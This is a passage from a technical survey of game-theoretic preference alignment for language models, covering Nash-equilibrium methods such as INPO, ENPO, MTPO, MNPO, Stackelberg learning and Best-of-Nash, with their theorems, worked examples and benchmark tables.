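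In the A–B–C example with a uniform distribution, f is 0.33 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.15 for C. Subtracting the differences in f from the log-odds leaves a balanced cycle, with 0.88 for A over B, 0.88 for B over C and 0.88 for C over A. The split depends on the distribution because f, like the Borda score, changes when the mix of responses changes, even if the preferences stay the same.

The trained model only partly separates the ranking from cyclic preferences. The vector part is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues report an average of about (0.13, −0.51) for one model, which is more than half the length of a single vector, so the vector part still contains some of the ranking.

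They also prove that a GPM with two coordinates cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. Each member would have to be less than half a turn ahead of that response, but a cycle has to go all the way round. Four coordinates can represent both. They further claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle cannot be represented together with a dominant response, but the proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. That cycle could be represented in two coordinates, leaving the rest free, so the example doesn't establish the claim.

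For training, Huang and colleagues pair HRC with Dynamic SPPO (DSPPO), a version of SPPO whose payoffs change between rounds. In round t, DSPPO multiplies the transitive part of the payoff by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The table shows results after three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In RewardBench 2, the annotator picks the best of several answers. AlpacaEval used GPT-4o-mini as the judge here, so the LC win rates are not comparable with those above.

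| Preference model and algorithm | RewardBench 2, 2B annotator | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | RewardBench 2, 8B annotator | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 55.9 | 40.1 | 40.9 | 70.1 | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 56.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 57.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 70.7 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 57.1 | 44.8 | 46.8 | 70.7 | 41.9 | 44.7 |

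HRC is the most accurate annotator with both base model sizes, by about one percentage point or less. Huang and colleagues highlight its lead on questions with several equally correct answers, where it scores 74.5% against 73.5% with the larger base model. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the lead would be one question.

The gain from DSPPO is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps. Its schedule gives the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the transitive part never drops below 1.58. The best policy in the table therefore came from a game with most of the cyclic part removed. Reversing the schedule, so that training began with the cyclic part alone, lowered the LC win rate with the larger annotator from 41.9% to 38.7%. Annotator accuracy was also a poor guide to LC win rate, since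 the larger HRC model was 14 points more accurate than the smaller one but produced policies that scored lower.

### Learning the game from limited comparisons

Fitting a general preference model takes more data than fitting a score, because the model can infer less about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose annotators find that A beats B 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, but nobody has compared B with C. A Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, 4 × 1.5 = 6, and predicts that C beats B 86% of the time. A general preference model has no basis for that prediction. If C does beat B, the equilibrium is to always answer C. If B beats C 70% of the time, as in the running example, the equilibrium is to answer C only half the time.

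Theorists express this as a coverage condition. Bounds for learning from n fixed comparisons usually have the form

duality gap ≤ constant · √( C · ln|𝒫| / n )

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions. Like the coverage term in DNO's theorem, C compares errors on the pairs that matter with errors on the data. For a game, the pairs that matter set the equilibrium policy against any rival that might beat it. If the data never include such a pair, C is infinite and the bound says nothing.

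*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), by Ye and colleagues, studies the regularized game in both the offline and online settings. With a fixed dataset, their method uses pessimistic estimates of the win rates, which steers the policy away from responses that the data barely cover. When the learner can request new comparisons, one policy plays the equilibrium of the estimated game, and a second, called the enhancer, looks for comparisons where the estimate is most uncertain. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, the online version's regret grows like √T, without an exponential dependence on 1/τ. However, every round requires fitting a preference model and solving a minimax problem.

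INPO avoids both, but in the worst case mentioned earlier it needs exponentially many samples. The equilibrium formula can make one response up to e^(1/τ) times more likely relative to another than it is under μ, so with a small τ the equilibrium can rely on a response that INPO almost never samples. Nan and colleagues prove that in such a game INPO's duality gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

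4n · (T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ))

for T rounds with n samples each. With the τ = 1/600 of the INPO experiments, the exponential is about 10⁶⁵.

Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds an explorer policy. After each update, ENPO searches for an explorer whose responses would best expose errors in the current policy. These are responses on which the current policy and some alternative disagree strongly, relative to how much they disagree on the pairs collected so far. The next round compares the explorer's responses with those of an earlier policy. A separate term rewards the new policy for keeping the previous policy's responses likely, which stops the exploration from destabilizing training.

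A second algorithm, BENPO, goes back to fitting a preference model and solving minimax problems to get a faster rate. The rate is faster because the KL penalty makes each player's payoff curved around its maximum, so an error of size ε in the estimated preferences adds about ε²/τ to a round's regret instead of ε. Since ε² falls roughly like 1/t, the total regret over T rounds grows like ln T.

The table gives the main terms, omitting constants and, except for BENPO, logarithms. Regret here is the sum of the duality gaps over the rounds.

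| Method | Regret after T rounds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, worst case | Proportional to T until the samples number about e^(1/(4τ)) | Samples from its own policy |
| Ye and colleagues, online | √T | Preference model and minimax solver |
| ENPO | √(C · T) / τ² | Search for an explorer policy |
| BENPO | d · ln T / τ | Preference model and minimax solver |

C and d are coverage coefficients for data that the learner collects itself. They are small when comparing some responses also constrains the learner's estimates for others, and large when each comparison gives information only about the responses compared.

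ENPO's bound is polynomial in 1/τ but still far from practical. With τ = 1/600, the factor 1/τ² is 360,000. The number of comparisons in round t also grows like t³, because ENPO re-estimates the win rate of every stored response against each new policy. A hundred rounds would take about 26 million comparisons.

DENPO, the version that Nan and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replaces the search with an approximation that needs less compute. In their comparison of step sizes, DENPO's LC win rate was 1.5 points lower than INPO's at INPO's default step size and higher only at larger steps. The stabilizing term may therefore explain more of the gain than exploration does. The annotator was a scalar reward model, so the experiment contained no cyclic preferences. The theory also assumes that the annotator is right about every response the explorer finds, including unfamiliar ones.

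## What the equilibrium delivers (2025 to 2026)

If the annotator is accurate and training reaches the equilibrium, whether the resulting policy is good depends on the equilibrium itself. Most theorems on this question apply to one prompt with n possible responses and no KL penalty. They also assume there are no ties, so a majority prefers one response in every pair.

### How often the equilibrium mixes responses

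The equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate how often that happens. (This is not the group behind COMAL.)

They first prove that a score can rank every pair of responses the way the majority does unless the majority's preferences contain a cycle. Even with a cycle, the equilibrium may not randomize between responses. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers D to all three, the equilibrium is to always answer D.

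The equilibrium and RLHF can also differ even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose two of five labelers rank three responses A–B–C and the other three rank them C–A–B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so the equilibrium is to always answer C. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, because A wins 70% of its comparisons and C only 60%. Liu and colleagues count this against RLHF, but two labelers rank C last and none ranks A last.

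For the probabilities, they assume that each labeler draws a complete ranking from a Luce model. Every response i has a positive weight λᵢ. The labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice in the same way, and so on. If the number of labelers m is at least three and stays fixed, and all weights lie between two positive constants, then

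P(some cycle exists) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

P(a Condorcet winner exists) ≈ n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring constants and logarithms

With three labelers, the second probability falls as 1/√n, and with any even number of labelers, it falls as 1/n. Liu and colleagues conclude that with many possible responses, the equilibrium is almost always a mixed strategy, which preserves minority preferences.

However, the cycles in this theorem come from having few labelers. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks i above j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. In an unlimited population, the majority would therefore prefer the response with the larger weight in any pair, and the response with the largest weight overall would be the Condorcet winner. If one response has twice the weight of another, a majority of three labelers prefers the lower-weight response 26% of the time, while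 a majority of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. A preference model trained on many people's comparisons is meant to represent the population, so the theorem gives little reason to expect cycles there. Liu and colleagues caution that labelers usually rank only a few responses, and that fine-tuning stops before RLHF collapses completely.

### Which payoffs keep losing responses out

Even without a Condorcet winner, some responses may be clearly worse than others. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium assigns zero probability to responses outside the Smith set.

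A response in the Smith set can still get zero probability at equilibrium. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A, each two thirds of the time. All four belong to the Smith set, but the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, worked out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* which other payoffs would keep these properties. They replace the win probability t with Ψ(t), where Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Each property in the table holds for all preferences if and only if Ψ meets the condition beside it and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

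| Property | Condition for t above 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Always chooses a Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Never leaves the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The win probability and its log-odds both meet all three conditions. Ψ can also represent the errors of a learned preference model. The first condition then means the equilibrium still finds a Condorcet winner as long as the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair, however inaccurate its percentages are.

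The last condition is stricter, because it requires the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to sum to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee this. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each wins 80% of the time, and all three beat D 55% of the time. A faulty model reports 60% instead of 80% when the first player has the winning response in the cycle, but is otherwise correct. Against an even mix of A, B and C, each of those responses scores 43.3% for the first player, while D scores 45%. In equilibrium, the first player always answers D, even though D loses to every other response. Averaging the model's probabilities for each response over both orders prevents this.

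### Matching the population's preferences

Shi and colleagues also consider a target from earlier work on RLHF that, unlike the equilibrium, would not leave a 49% minority with nothing. When preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r, the preference-matching policy is

π(y) = exp( r(y) ) / sum over y′ of exp( r(y′) )

When preferences between two responses split 51–49, it reproduces that split. Under the Luce model, it picks each response with probability equal to its share of first choices, so it is equivalent to random dictatorship.

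Shi and colleagues prove that no practical choice of payoffs makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. They assume that the payoff for a pair of different responses is a smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities, that every response has the same payoff C against itself, and that neither f nor C depends on the target or on n.

The argument starts from the fact that, if the equilibrium is unique and uses every response, the first player's average payoff must be the same whichever response the opponent gives. Requiring this for all targets leaves only payoffs of the form

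f( πᵢ / πⱼ ) = d + e · πⱼ / πᵢ, with C = d − e · (n − 1)

Because C cannot depend on n, the number of possible responses, e must be zero. Every payoff is then the same constant, which makes every policy an equilibrium. If the payoffs may depend on n, setting d = 0 and e = −1 produces the target, but n is enormous and unknown for a language model.

The impossibility may matter less than it seems, because the preference-matching target depends on how many versions of an answer are available. If two answers have equal scores, the preference-matching policy gives each 50%. Adding an equally good paraphrase of one raises that answer's total share to two thirds, although nobody's opinion has changed. Adding exact copies does not affect the equilibrium of the unpenalized game.

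### What the KL penalty changes

The theorem on preference matching does not cover the regularized game. With two responses, the equilibrium formula becomes

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = μ(y₁) / μ(y₂) · exp( ( P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2 ) / τ )

A minority answer therefore keeps some probability as long as μ can produce it. The table shows how often the regularized equilibrium gives the majority's answer when μ gives both answers equally often. The last two columns use the penalties from the Nash-MD and INPO experiments.

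| Share who prefer the answer | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.008 | τ = 1/600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 77.7% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 59.9% | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 76.9% | 95.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.25, the equilibrium roughly matches the population unless the majority is large. Using log-odds as the payoff makes the match exact when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. The payoff is then r(y) − r(y′), the opponent's term r(y′) cancels, and the equilibrium is the standard RLHF solution with τ in place of β. With a uniform μ and τ = 1, this solution is the preference-matching policy. But for a language model, a uniform μ would give gibberish as much probability as fluent text.

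With a realistic reference policy μ, the penalty preserves μ's tendencies, which may not reflect the minority's views. For example, if μ gives the majority's answer 10% of the time, 51% of people prefer that answer and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives it 11% of the time. The guarantees about Condorcet winners and the Smith set hold only in the limit as τ goes to zero, because for any positive τ, every response that μ can produce keeps some probability.

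In exchange, the equilibrium becomes more stable. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can change the unpenalized equilibrium, no matter how close the copy is. If y beats x 50.1% of the time, the equilibrium between the two is to always answer y. Adding x′, a paraphrase of x that beats y 50.1% of the time and loses to x by the same margin, creates a cycle. The equilibrium then gives each response a probability of one third.

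With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 and a μ that gives half its probability to y and half to the versions of x, y has about half the probability both before and after the change. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for smooth, strongly convex penalties, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. The bound also limits how far errors in an estimated preference model can move the equilibrium, but it is weak when the penalty is small.

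### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. A majority with a slight preference can therefore outvote a minority with a strong one.

The game reflects some of that information if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose an annotator whose rewards for two responses differ by d picks the better one with probability σ(b · d), where b measures how decisive annotators are. In one example, 60% of annotators value x at 0.1 and y at 0, while the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 0.9. The average value is 0.06 for x and 0.36 for y. With b = 10, the first group picks x only 73% of the time, so x wins 44% of all comparisons and the equilibrium is to answer y. With b = 20, x wins 53% and the equilibrium switches to x, even though its average value is one sixth of y's.

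Halpern and colleagues report a bound on this loss in terms of distortion, which is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy a rule chooses. If annotators' rewards are normalized and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the equilibrium's distortion is at most about b/2 when b is large. No rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case, apart from lower-order terms. The result extends to the KL-regularized game for any μ and τ, if the equilibrium is compared with the best policy that is no further from μ than the equilibrium is.

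This reply to the objection covers only average value. A developer might also want to avoid answers that benefit some people at others' expense. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views, so no training method can distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator would be enough under mild conditions. How long annotators take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

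### Different answers to the same prompt

When there is no Condorcet winner, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which is more acceptable for a poem than for medical advice. If every wording of one substantive answer beats every wording of the others, the Smith set contains only versions of that answer, so only the wording varies.

Liu and colleagues defend mixing for prompts that ask for opinions, because always giving one answer would suppress the others. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from a mixture of policies preserves diversity over repeated use, which is especially valuable in creative work. But the equilibrium's probabilities don't necessarily match the size of each group, as the example from Munos and colleagues showed, and a user who asks once sees only one answer. Halpern and colleagues list alternatives that avoid this problem, such as presenting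 several answers together, writing a consensus statement, or choosing a policy that fits the user's stated preferences.

### Pessimism and the Markov-chain alternative

The equilibrium protects against the strongest possible rival, but a deployed model may never face one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) argues that this makes the objective more pessimistic than RLHF's and perhaps unsuitable for fine-tuning. It also argues that improving answers in sequence, each responding to the last, is more natural than having two players choose simultaneously.

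Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF), replaces the current response y with a new response y′ drawn with probability

K(y → y′) ∝ μ(y′) · exp( U(y′, y) )

U(y′, y) measures how strongly people prefer y′ to y. Setting it to (P(y′ ≻ y) − 1/2) / τ gives the same payoffs as the regularized game. Training, or sampling, starts from μ and applies K repeatedly until the distribution of responses stops changing, and this stationary distribution is the target.

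For a given distribution of current responses, one MCHF step maximizes the average of U minus a KL penalty. The best regularized reply maximizes the same quantity, but its new response must be independent of the current one. MCHF lets the new response depend on the current one, so each step can achieve a higher average payoff. This helps a user who has seen an answer and wants a better one, but it doesn't directly help someone who sees only the final answer.

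Koriyama and Liang prove that the stationary distribution is unique and that each step multiplies the distance to it by at most

min( 1 − e^(−2s), s )

where s measures how far U is from a difference of scores. (More precisely, s is the largest error in the best approximation of U by one function of y′ plus one function of y.) In the A–B–C example, s = 0.2/τ. With τ = 0.5, each step removes at least 60% of the distance, but with τ = 0.05 the guarantee drops to about 0.03%.

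When s is zero, MCHF, the regularized equilibrium and RLHF all have the same solution, so there is no extra pessimism to avoid. For small s, Koriyama and Liang prove that MCHF and the equilibrium differ by much less than s. The first step of each approximates RLHF with a response's average payoff against μ as the reward, and the second step adds the main correction for cycles. Koriyama and Liang therefore suggest that two rounds of training may capture most of the benefit.

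The A–B–C example shows where the two methods separate. The last column gives the win rate of a rival that always answers A.

| Policy, with a uniform μ | A | B | C | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.5 | 37.7% | 30.3% | 32.0% | 56% |
| MCHF, τ = 0.5 | 37.4% | 30.6% | 32.0% | 56% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.05 | 41% | 16% | 42% | 51% |
| MCHF, τ = 0.05 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 56% |

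With a weak penalty, MCHF mostly jumps from A to C to B and back to A, so it gives the three responses nearly equal probability whatever the margins are.

MCHF can also give almost no probability to a Condorcet winner. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and D beats all three 51% of the time. With τ = 0.05 and a uniform μ, the equilibrium gives D a probability of 29%, which rises to 100% as τ falls to zero. MCHF gives D less than 0.1%, because from any response in the cycle it almost always moves to the one that beats that response 90% of the time. MCHF therefore avoids pessimism partly by giving up the equilibrium's main guarantee.

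Koriyama and Liang's evidence comes from small examples, with no test on a language model. In a simulation with 20 options and weak cycles, MCHF and the equilibrium were nearly the same, and the theory accurately predicted how they differed from RLHF. In another example, three annotators' rankings form a symmetric cycle, and one annotator keeps requesting answers until their favourite appears. This takes three tries on average when sampling from the equilibrium, and two when always moving to the answer that most annotators prefer to the last one. But drawing answers at random without repeats also takes two, so the example does not show that using preferences helps.

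## Conversations, more players and other forms of the game (2024 to 2026)

In the preference game, two players each submit one answer to a prompt without seeing the other's. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups varied this approach by comparing whole conversations, adding players, letting one player move second, or solving the game without training a model.

### Whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) have the policy write one side of a conversation while a user, or a program simulating one, writes the other. The annotator picks the better of two finished conversations that began from the same prompt.

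Comparing single turns would give the model more direct feedback, but it can mislead. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer well should ask the user for more, but an annotator who hasn't seen how the conversation continues may find the question less helpful than a direct answer. The question's value also depends on how the policy uses the reply, so it changes during training.

The algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), therefore estimates a value for every turn. Let x be the conversation so far and y the policy's next turn. The value Qₜ(x, y) is the average, over the ways the conversation may continue under the current policy πₜ, of

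P(finished conversation ≻ πₜ) − τ · (KL penalties over the remaining turns)

The opposing conversations start from the original prompt, not from x. A turn must therefore do well against everything the policy might have done, including conversations that never reach x. The update is regularized mirror descent, as in INPO, with Q in place of the win rate:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1−ητ) · μ(y | x)^(ητ) · exp( η · Qₜ(x, y) )

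Updating each turn separately still solves the whole game, for two reasons. The KL divergence between two policies' conversations is the sum of their average divergences at each turn, because both policies face the same user and the user's probabilities cancel. The difference between two policies' regularized win rates also splits into one term per turn. Adding up the one-step bounds for all the turns gives a bound on the last policy for conversations of H turns:

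KL(π* ‖ πₜ) ≤ 32 · H · Q_max² / ( τ² · (t + 1) )

Q_max is at most the larger of 1 and 4τH · log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest nonzero probability that μ gives to any turn. When the second quantity is larger, τ cancels and the bound becomes 512 · H³ · log²(1/μ_min) / (t + 1). With H = 10 turns and log μ_min = −100, the bound is about 5 billion / (t + 1).

The practical version trains a second network to predict each turn's value and updates the policy with policy gradients. It omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. A variant called MTPO-τ plays the geometric mixture against itself, which extends Nash-MD to conversations.

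Lang and colleagues tested both on Education Dialogue, where a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without information about the student's preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra generated the original dialogues, labeled the preference data and judged the final comparison. The table shows how often MTPO-τ won.

| Opponent | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
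| Supervised model | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| RLHF on single turns | 72.3 | 93 to 95 |
| RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2 | 86.1 |

(The range reflects two entries in the paper that don't sum to 100%.) A smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, gave narrower margins in a test with three training runs per method. MTPO-τ beat RLHF on whole conversations 58.8% of the time and MTPO 56.1%. In the same test, Nash-MD won only 37% of the time against RLHF when both were trained on single-turn comparisons. Lang and colleagues think that the single-turn preferences were inaccurate and that Nash-MD moved further from μ to exploit them.

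In their second experiment, a car dealer negotiates with a customer, and preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model of the sale price, so they can't form cycles. Trained from preference data, MTPO earned an average reward of 58.6 and RLHF earned 53.2, while reinforcement learning on the price itself earned 58.4. This suggests that cycles don't explain MTPO's advantage over RLHF. The preference model was probably just a better training signal than the reward model. The models were small, and other language models played the students and customers.

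### More than two players

Multiplayer Nash preference optimization (MNPO) appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a different group from the SPPO team, argue that a single opponent cannot reflect the variety of real preferences. With n players, player i maximizes

P( yᵢ is preferred to the other n − 1 responses ) − τ · KL(πᵢ ‖ μ)

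At a symmetric equilibrium, all the players use the same policy, each wins 1/n of the time, and none can gain by switching alone.

This can differ a lot from the two-player solution. Suppose 51% of people prefer x to y. With two players and no KL penalty, the equilibrium is to always answer x. With three players and an annotator who picks the best of three responses, always answering x is no longer an equilibrium. If two players answer x, the third can answer y and win 49% of the time instead of 33%. The symmetric equilibrium gives x 53% and y 47%, close to the 51% and 49% of people who prefer each.

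But the guarantee against arbitrary opponents no longer holds. In a Nash equilibrium with three or more players, no player can gain by switching policies alone, but a player is not protected when several others change theirs. For example, if one opponent always answers x and the other always answers y, the equilibrium policy wins only 25% of the time.

The MNPO algorithm doesn't use best-of-n comparisons, however. Its update averages a response's pairwise win rates against the other players:

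πᵢ_next(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the other players' πⱼ(y)) · exp( η · average over j of P(y ≻ πⱼ) )

If all the players start from the same policy, their policies stay identical and their update is the ordinary multiplicative-weights update. The symmetric equilibrium is also the same as in the two-player game, because the average win rate against n − 1 copies of a policy equals the win rate against one copy.

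In practice, the other players are earlier checkpoints of the same model. The loss fits

log( π(y⁺) / π(y⁻) ) − sum over j of λⱼ · log( πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁺) / πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁻) )

to a target, with a weight λⱼ for each checkpoint. The pairs of responses still come from the current policy alone. The checkpoints therefore change the anchor, the policy each step starts from, rather than the opponent that responses have to beat. Wu and colleagues present many older methods as special cases, but they do so by counting reference policies as players. INPO, which solves a two-player game, becomes a three-player method on this count.

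They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is within sampling error. Its lead on Arena-Hard is larger, but GPT-5 scored 41.4 in the same evaluation, below the much weaker Llama-3.3-70B at 59.2, which casts doubt on the setup. MNPO was the only method to score above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, solving one problem in thirty (3.33%).

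None of this tests the argument for more players, because the annotator was the reward model ArmoRM, so the training preferences contained neither cycles nor separate groups of annotators. Wu and colleagues also tuned MNPO's checkpoint weights, which the other methods don't have.

### Moving second

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) let the follower see the leader's actual answer y before writing its own, y′. Each player has its own KL penalty, with strength τ_L for the leader and τ_F for the follower. SGPO also uses a Stackelberg game, but its second player chooses the preference distribution instead of a response.

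The follower only has to improve on an answer it can see. Its best policy is

ω(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp( P(y′ ≻ y) / τ_F )

where ω_ref is the follower's reference policy. If ω_ref ignores y and equals μ, this is the transition rule of Koriyama and Liang's Markov-chain method.

Substituting the follower's reply into the objective gives every leader's answer a fixed score:

V(y) = −τ_F · log( average over y′ from ω_ref of exp( −P(y ≻ y′) / τ_F ) )

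The leader's best policy is then the standard RLHF solution, with V as the reward and τ_L as the penalty, so cyclic preferences no longer make the leader's target move. When τ_F is large, V is close to the average win rate against ω_ref, which IPO uses. When τ_F is small, V approaches the answer's lowest win rate against any response.

In the A–B–C example, those lowest win rates are 40% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Without penalties, the leader always answers A and the follower always replies with C. Neither needs to randomize, which Pásztor and colleagues consider an advantage where users want consistent answers. But the leader now wins only 40% of the time, because the follower sees its answer before replying.

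The leader still chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, but otherwise it may choose a response that loses to every other response more than half the time. Suppose again that A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and that all three beat D 55% of the time. The lowest win rate is 20% for A, B and C and 45% for D, so the leader always answers D, while the simultaneous game's equilibrium never gives D.

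The follower makes up for this at inference, when a user can ask for another attempt. In a symmetric cycle of three answers, the follower always produces a given user's favorite within three tries, while three independent samples from the Nash equilibrium include it only 70% of the time. Drawing answers at random without repeats would do equally well, as in Koriyama and Liang's similar example.

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both players by gradient steps, with larger steps for the follower so that it keeps up with the leader. One network plays both roles. As the follower, it receives the user's request, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. The convergence guarantee applies to the policies averaged over training, not to the final one.

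Pásztor and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model fitted to human ratings of five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Judged by that model, the leader beat Nash-MD-PG 50.3% of the time and the follower beat it 59.4% of the time. Having a second attempt doesn't by itself explain the follower's gain, because when Nash-MD-PG received the same instruction to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time. The Stackelberg follower improved Nash-MD-PG's answers 60% of the time, although it had never trained on them.

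A larger run started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter annotator.

| Model | LC win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 67.5 |
| DPO from the same start | 33.4 | 75.2 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 61.9 |

IFEval measures whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The follower scored almost 10 points below the leader. The starting model's score had dropped similarly, to 59.9%, when it used the follower's prompt before any training, so the longer prompt probably causes most of the loss.

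### Solving the game at inference

One can solve the game exactly if the set of answers is small enough. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) does this separately for each prompt, without changing the model. Its Best-of-Nash algorithm samples N responses from μ, has a preference model compare every pair, and finds the equilibrium of the resulting N × N game by linear programming. It then draws the final answer from that equilibrium. The algorithm only needs to sample from the model, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are private.

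Best-of-N, the more familiar method, scores N responses with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If one response beats all the others, Best-of-Nash always returns it. So the two methods give the same answer when Best-of-Nash uses a preference model built from the reward scores. They can differ when the preference model ranks the responses differently or its preferences form a cycle.

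In the A–B–C example with a uniform μ, three samples often miss one of the responses, and Best-of-Nash returns A 33% of the time, B 30% and C 37%. With ten samples, the frequencies are 33%, 18% and 49%, close to the exact equilibrium.

Most of the computation goes into the comparisons. For 64 responses, best-of-N needs 64 scores and Best-of-Nash needs 2,016 comparisons, although the General Preference Model would need only 64 forward passes to make them. The linear program takes time on the order of N^3.5, which for N = 64 is small compared with thousands of neural network runs. Hosseini and colleagues also offer a solver that needs less computation, Nash Mirror Descent, which applies an optimistic update like ONPO's to the sampled responses and averages the results. Averaging is practical here because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

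The guarantee for Best-of-Nash is

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C, if N ≥ 4 · C · log(2/ε)

Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from μ, and C is the largest average, across all policies π, of π(y)/μ(y) over responses y from π. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. The bound doesn't get worse as N grows, whereas best-of-N can start to pick answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

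For a language model, though, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The policy that maximizes the average always gives μ's least likely response, so C is one divided by that response's probability. With three equally likely responses and ε = 0.05, C is 3, and 45 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.45. If the least likely response has a log-probability of −100, C is about 10⁴³. A preference model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a rare response, and Best-of-Nash will choose that response if it turns up in the sample and appears to beat the rest.

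Hosseini and colleagues report that both of their algorithms clearly beat the base model on three datasets and matched the win rate of fine-tuned models on TL;DR summaries. However, Best-of-Nash has to sample and compare N responses for every prompt, while the computation for fine-tuning is done only once.

### Images

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the regularized game to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so the method, Diff.-NPO, works with the whole sequence of denoising steps and assumes that preferences depend only on the final image. The loss uses the model's error in predicting the noise at a randomly chosen step in place of the log-probability.

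The derivation follows INPO, with an anchor that mixes the previous policy and μ. But Hu and colleagues replace INPO's squared loss with DPO's logistic loss, because the win rates in the exact target are hard to estimate. This loss rewards the right ordering of two images without setting the size of the gap. As with iterative DPO, this approximates the intended update only when most comparisons are fairly even. Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images, and report consistent gains over earlier preference-based methods.

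## What the benchmark gains show (2024 to 2026)

Nearly every method that aims for the equilibrium has raised some model's AlpacaEval score. Rosset and colleagues concluded that DNO made a 7-billion-parameter model outperform Mistral Large and older versions of GPT-4. But these methods also train the model on fresh samples of its own answers, labeled by a strong annotator, and DNO adds answers from a teacher model. Any of these could raise the score without bringing the policy closer to an equilibrium, and a judge with preferences similar to the annotator's would exaggerate the gain.

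### An independent test of DNO

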